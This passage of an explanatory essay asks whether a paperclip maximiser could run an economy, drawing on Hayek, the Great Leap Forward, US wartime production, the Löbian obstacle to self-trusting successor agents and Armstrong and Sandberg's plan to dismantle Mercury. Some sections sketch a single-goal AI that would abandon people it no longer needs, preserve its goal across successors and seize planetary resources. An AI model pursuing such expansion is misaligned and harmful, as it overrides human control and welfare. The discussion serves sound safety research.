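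In later work, Hayek distinguished an organisation, which someone arranges to serve a purpose, from a spontaneous order such as a market, which has rules but no purpose of its own. A firm is an organisation, and the economy it trades in is a spontaneous order. On this view, a paperclip maximiser would be trying to turn a whole economy into a single organisation.

Some of Hayek's argument depends on the technology of 1945. A planner with a sensor on every pump could collect far more than monthly totals and would not have to lump unlike things together. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the planner would still have to work out which readings matter and act on them before they are out of date.

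### China's steel target

The Great Leap Forward, which China began in 1958, staked the country's economy on a few production targets. China had made just over five million tonnes of steel in 1957. According to Project Syndicate's *China's Excess-Capacity Nightmare* (2009), Mao Zedong expected 80 to 100 million tonnes a year by 1962, which would have required output to grow by at least 74% a year. FOTOE's *Mass Steelmaking Movement* describes the party leaders' decision in August 1958 to double production within the year.

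Much of the extra metal was supposed to come from small furnaces. *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, by the historian Donald Wagner, reports that the official count of small steelworks rose from 50,000 at the end of July to 350,000 in mid-September. Mao then visited a traditional works, was impressed by how simple it looked, and called on everyone to make iron and steel. According to James Madison University, nearly 100 million people took part.

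Workers had to judge the furnaces by sound, smell and colour, which took a long apprenticeship to learn. According to Wagner, the people who could do this lived in the poorest and most isolated regions, where villagers had never stopped making iron. The engineers and economists who might have warned the government had lost their jobs or their influence in a political campaign the year before. In a survey of 104 of the more serious small ironworks, a tonne of iron cost between 108 and 852 yuan to make, at a time when an industrial worker earned about 50 yuan a month.

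In 1959 the Chinese government reported that the country had made 13.7 million tonnes of pig iron in 1958, including 9.5 million from modern plants. This total excluded another four to five million tonnes fit only for simple tools. Even if the 100 million people made all the iron that didn't come from modern plants, they made less than 100 kilograms each.

Wagner thinks most accounts exaggerate the failure because they treat every small furnace as one of the peasants' backyard furnaces. The backyard furnace campaign lasted only a couple of months. Larger traditional furnaces in Sichuan and Hunan made useful iron for local needs and for the big steelworks. He also suspects that much of the iron left rusting for years was usable, but nobody could transport it to where it was wanted.

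The damage to farming was far worse. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, report that the government moved 16.4 million rural workers to the cities in 1958, about twice the previous year's industrial workforce. The grain harvest fell by 15% in 1959 and by another 16% in 1960. Estimates of early deaths from the famine range from 18 to 30 million.

An and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributed to the fall in grain output:

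| Cause | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The state took too much grain, so farmers were too hungry to work well | 51.7% |
| Workers and land went to other uses | 28.6% |
| Wasteful communal dining | 17.5% |
| Bad weather | 16.2% |
| More machinery and fertiliser | −15.8% |

The first two causes add up to about 80%. Li and Yang reduced this to 61% in a later version of the study, *The Great Leap Forward*. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but in both versions, government policy accounts for most of the fall.

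False reports made the first cause worse. Local officials competed to claim enormous harvests, and the government based its demands on those claims. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes of grain and the state takes a quarter of whatever the village reports. An honest report leaves the village 75 tonnes, but if an official reports 200, the state takes 50 and leaves only 50. The villagers then have less strength to plant the next crop, so the next harvest is smaller. If the official reports 200 tonnes again, the state takes an even larger share of it.

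### How much of this came from having one goal

Several of the Great Leap Forward's failures had little to do with having one goal, so it is an imperfect guide to how a paperclip economy would work. The government took too many people off the land because it believed that collective farms would greatly increase harvests. A planner with twenty goals and the same belief would have made the same mistake.

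Officials exaggerated the harvest because they had goals of their own. They wanted promotion or feared what would happen if they told the truth. If every official had wanted only more steel, none would have had a reason to lie about the grain that steelworkers needed to eat.

Steel output was also a poor measure of progress towards Mao's goal of making China an industrial power, because unusable iron still counted towards the total. A paperclip maximiser would have the same difficulty inside its own organisation. If it judged its mills by tonnes, some would make heavy, useless steel. But it would have a strong reason to notice, because useless steel makes no paperclips, and it could change how it judged the mills without changing its final goal.

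The Chinese government did badly even by its own aims, because starving farmers grow less grain, and a country without grain can't build up its industry. A competent planner that cared only about steel in the long run would have fed the farmers, but only for as long as it needed them. The danger that it would then stop feeding them does come from its goal. In practice, such a planner may also notice hunger only when production falls, whereas one that cared about hunger for its own sake would pay attention to it immediately.

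### A wartime plan that worked

The American economy in the Second World War is a more encouraging example. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000.

The government first tried to direct materials by giving urgent orders a priority rating, but it gave so many orders the top rating that the ratings became almost meaningless. From 1943 it used the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the War Production Board estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium would be available and divided it among a small number of claimants, such as the army and the navy. Each claimant shared out its allotment among its contractors, who made most of the detailed decisions.

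The planners controlled three metals closely and left much of the rest to companies that knew their own factories. They also had advantages that China lacked in 1958, including a large modern industry and experienced engineers. Aircraft production was hard to fake because pilots would soon find out whether the planes flew. But the effort lasted only a few years, and the companies still wanted profits and their workers still wanted wages. It is good evidence that a dominant aim can direct a national economy for a while, but not that an economy can run for centuries with no other aims.

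### Prices in a paperclip economy

A maximiser could accept most of Hayek's argument and use prices itself. Hayek points out that even a single mind in charge of a small economy would need something like prices. It couldn't reconsider the whole plan every time something changed, so it would give each scarce resource a number that reflected its importance to the plan.

In a paperclip economy, these numbers could be in paperclips. Suppose a unit of electricity is worth two clips, and a mine's pump uses 500 units a day. The pump costs 1,000 clips a day to run and gives access to ore worth 1,400, so the mine's manager keeps it on. If a dam breaks and the price of electricity rises to three clips, the pump costs 1,500 and the manager switches it off, without needing to know about the dam. If switching off the pump would permanently flood the mine, the manager also has to guess how long the high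 price will last, and can't work that out from the current price alone.

The maximiser wouldn't have to calculate every price in advance. Hayek was responding to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended what he called market socialism, in which a planning board sets prices by trial and error. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.

Market prices reflect what many different people want. The price of tin depends on how much people want tinned food, solder and toys, and only they know how much they want each. An agent running a paperclip economy lacks this information, but it doesn't need most of it because it already knows what everything is for. It still has to find out what resources it has and what it can do with them, and Hayek's argument about local knowledge applies fully to that.

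A stronger version of the objection is about guesses about the future. In a market, people who disagree about whether copper will become scarce can each bet their own money, and those who are usually wrong run out. Companies also make things that later turn out to be useful for something else. The Wright brothers paid for their flight experiments with the profits of their bicycle shop, which existed because people wanted to ride bicycles. A maximiser could give its divisions separate budgets and reward good forecasts, but it would have to deliberately create some of the variety that a market gets from people's different tastes.

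Prices don't prevent large mistakes either. After decades of reform, China made over half of the world's steel, according to MacroPolo's *Leaping Backward and Reforming Forward* (2018). Project Syndicate had already reported that the country's excess industrial capacity alarmed its planners.

### Delegating across distance

Managers can use prices to work out how to serve the goal, but prices don't make them want to serve it. A maximiser could pay bonuses for production, as many companies do, but some managers would then exaggerate their output. Or it could put copies of itself in charge. A copy that wanted paperclips for their own sake would gain nothing by reporting clips that didn't exist. Copies could still make mistakes, though, and many could make the same one.

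Distance makes this choice more pressing. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a machine there would wait between 6 and 45 minutes for an answer, during which a furnace could explode. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so instructions or prices from Earth would be more than four years out of date when they arrived.

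A distant manager therefore has to decide for itself. Fixed rules would cover routine work, but nobody could write a rule for every accident on an unfamiliar planet. The manager needs a standard for judging situations nobody foresaw, and the natural choice is the final goal.

Copying a goal exactly is fairly easy, since a computer can check the copied file against the original. But the maximiser would want successors that understand more than it does, and these are much harder to build because it can't predict everything they will do.

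### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. They considered agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goal, which then do the same. They called these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced their work, explains why they looked for something like mathematical proof. Testing leaves some chance of disaster at every redesign, and the chances add up. If each redesign has a 0.1% chance of destroying the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand redesigns.

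The difficulty they found is easiest to follow in the mathematician Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). In his example, a machine may take a certain action only when it has established that a statement A is true. It reasons in a formal system S, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. To save time, it builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

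The machine now knows that S can prove A, but to act, it has to know that A is true. It therefore needs the principle "if S proves A, then A is true". But a theorem Martin Löb proved in the 1950s shows that if S is consistent, it can prove this principle only for statements it can already prove. The machine therefore has to check the assistant's whole proof line by line, which defeats the purpose of having an assistant.

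The reason is surprising but fairly short:

1. Suppose S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true".
2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that amounts to "if S proves L, then A is true".
3. If S proves L, it can also prove that it has done so. Putting this together with what L states, it can prove A.
4. By step 1, A is then true. So S has shown that if it proves L, A is true.
5. But that is what L states, so S has now proved L.
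6. From L, and the fact that it has proved L, S concludes that A is true.

The argument works for any statement A, so a system that trusted all of its own proofs could prove that 0 = 1, or that melting every paperclip would produce more paperclips.

The same problem arises with successors. A maximiser could design a successor that acts only after proving in S that its action won't reduce the number of paperclips. It could verify that the successor would follow this rule, but it couldn't conclude that the successor's actions wouldn't reduce the number, because that would mean trusting proofs in S that it hadn't seen. A strong system can prove that certain weaker ones are reliable, so the maximiser could give its successor a weaker system, but then each generation would be worse at mathematics than the one before.

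### Partial solutions

Weaver notes that the designers can easily fix the simplest case by telling the machine to treat "S proves A" as permission to act, just like A itself. This doesn't cover every case. The machine may know that, for each future year, S can prove that a mine won't flood that year, yet still be unable to prove that the mine will never flood.

Weaver's own solution replaces truth with "assertibility", which means having a perfect justification. He constructs a system that can prove all of its own theorems are assertible. To avoid contradictions, he gives up some ordinary logic and the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. An agent could use this system to act on its assistant's proofs if the agent's designers let it act on assertible statements.

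Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle. In one, each generation trusts the next for one step fewer than the previous generation trusted it, but the number of steps can start as high as anyone likes. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power, which includes any agent that could run an economy.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief if the agents they describe can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid it.

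Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this. They use a practical definition of trust, in which an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

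Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its entire policy in advance and its success depends only on its outward behaviour. But no real agent could decide in advance what to do in every possible situation, and an agent that decides each case separately can get a worse result. Suppose it has to choose between a green button and a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, it does best to press red now, and it may end up with $5 when it could have had $10.

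They can rule out such cases by assuming that the agent never has this sort of coordination problem, but they call that assumption bold and unjustifiable. They describe all their results as sketches.

Checking successors also has a general limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether a given property will survive the next self-modification. The property may still survive, and it may be possible to prove this for particular programs. Programmers can prove that many programs will eventually stop, although no algorithm can decide this for every program. A maximiser could similarly use only designs it knew how to check, and do without some better ones.

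*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews the theory and recent experiments. The formal results on whether agents keep their goals apply only to idealised agents under certain conditions. What happens when systems based on language models revise themselves many times is still an open question.

These problems seem to threaten the goal more than the economy. People hire managers and elect governments without proving anything about them, and have still built railways. A paperclip maximiser could also delegate without proof whenever the expected gain in paperclips was large enough. If it misjudged a successor, the mines might keep running, but perhaps for a purpose other than making paperclips.

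### Taking Mercury apart

Physics puts few limits on how large such an economy could become. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would supply the energy to mine the metal for the next.

They make these assumptions:

- The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
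- A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors becomes useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy goes into launching material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre.
- It takes five years to turn the material into working collectors.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors receives 9 billion watts. A third of that, 3 billion watts, becomes useful energy. A tenth of this, 300 million watts, is enough to launch about 33 kilograms per second. Half of the launched material becomes collectors, adding 4.3 square metres every second. After five years, the machines have material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

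If every batch starts work at the end of its five years, the total area multiplies by about 670 each time, which is more than nine doublings:

| Years | Area of collectors in km² | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A small solar farm |
| 5 | 670 | Slightly smaller than Singapore |
| 10 | 450,000 | Sweden |
| 15 | 300 million | Twice the Earth's land area |
| 20 | 200 billion | About 400 times the Earth's whole surface |
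| 25 | 140 trillion | 0.3% of the full swarm |
| 30 | 42,000 trillion | The full swarm, with Mercury used up |

Armstrong and Sandberg's more detailed calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years. The result isn't very sensitive to the details. If each collector started work exactly five years after its metal left the ground, the digging would take about 36 years. If the collectors were a tenth as efficient, it would take a little over nine cycles, or about 46 years.

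The numbers in this calculation would be the same for an agent that wanted paperclips, knowledge or human happiness, as long as it had some use for the energy and no objection to losing Mercury. Its goal would matter afterwards, when it decided what to do with the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe and leave the question of motives until later. They think it unlikely that a real society would concentrate so completely on one aim.

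The calculation also leaves out nearly everything Hayek thought was difficult. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task that can be performed, including building new factories. The five-year delay stays the same however much material there is, so the factories, launchers and repair crews must also multiply by 670 in each cycle. In the last four years, they would have to handle tens of billions of times as much material per year as the world's steel industry does now. A fault in a design the machines had copied trillions of times could stop the work, and a signal would take more than six minutes to cross the swarm. The estimate is good evidence that energy and raw materials wouldn't be the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that anyone could organise the work.

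The machines could use the finished swarm to send self-copying probes to other galaxies. Sending probes with 30-gram payloads to some 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light would take about six hours of the swarm's output, while 500-tonne payloads would take 11,400 years of output. The probes would travel directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star.

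Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could more easily keep the same motives everywhere with so few generations of probes. If each act of copying had a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, a probe two generations from home would have a 98% chance of keeping the original one. After 200 generations of short hops, the chance would be only 13%. But a probe that worked for a billion years after it arrived might redesign itself many times, and each redesign could also change the goal.
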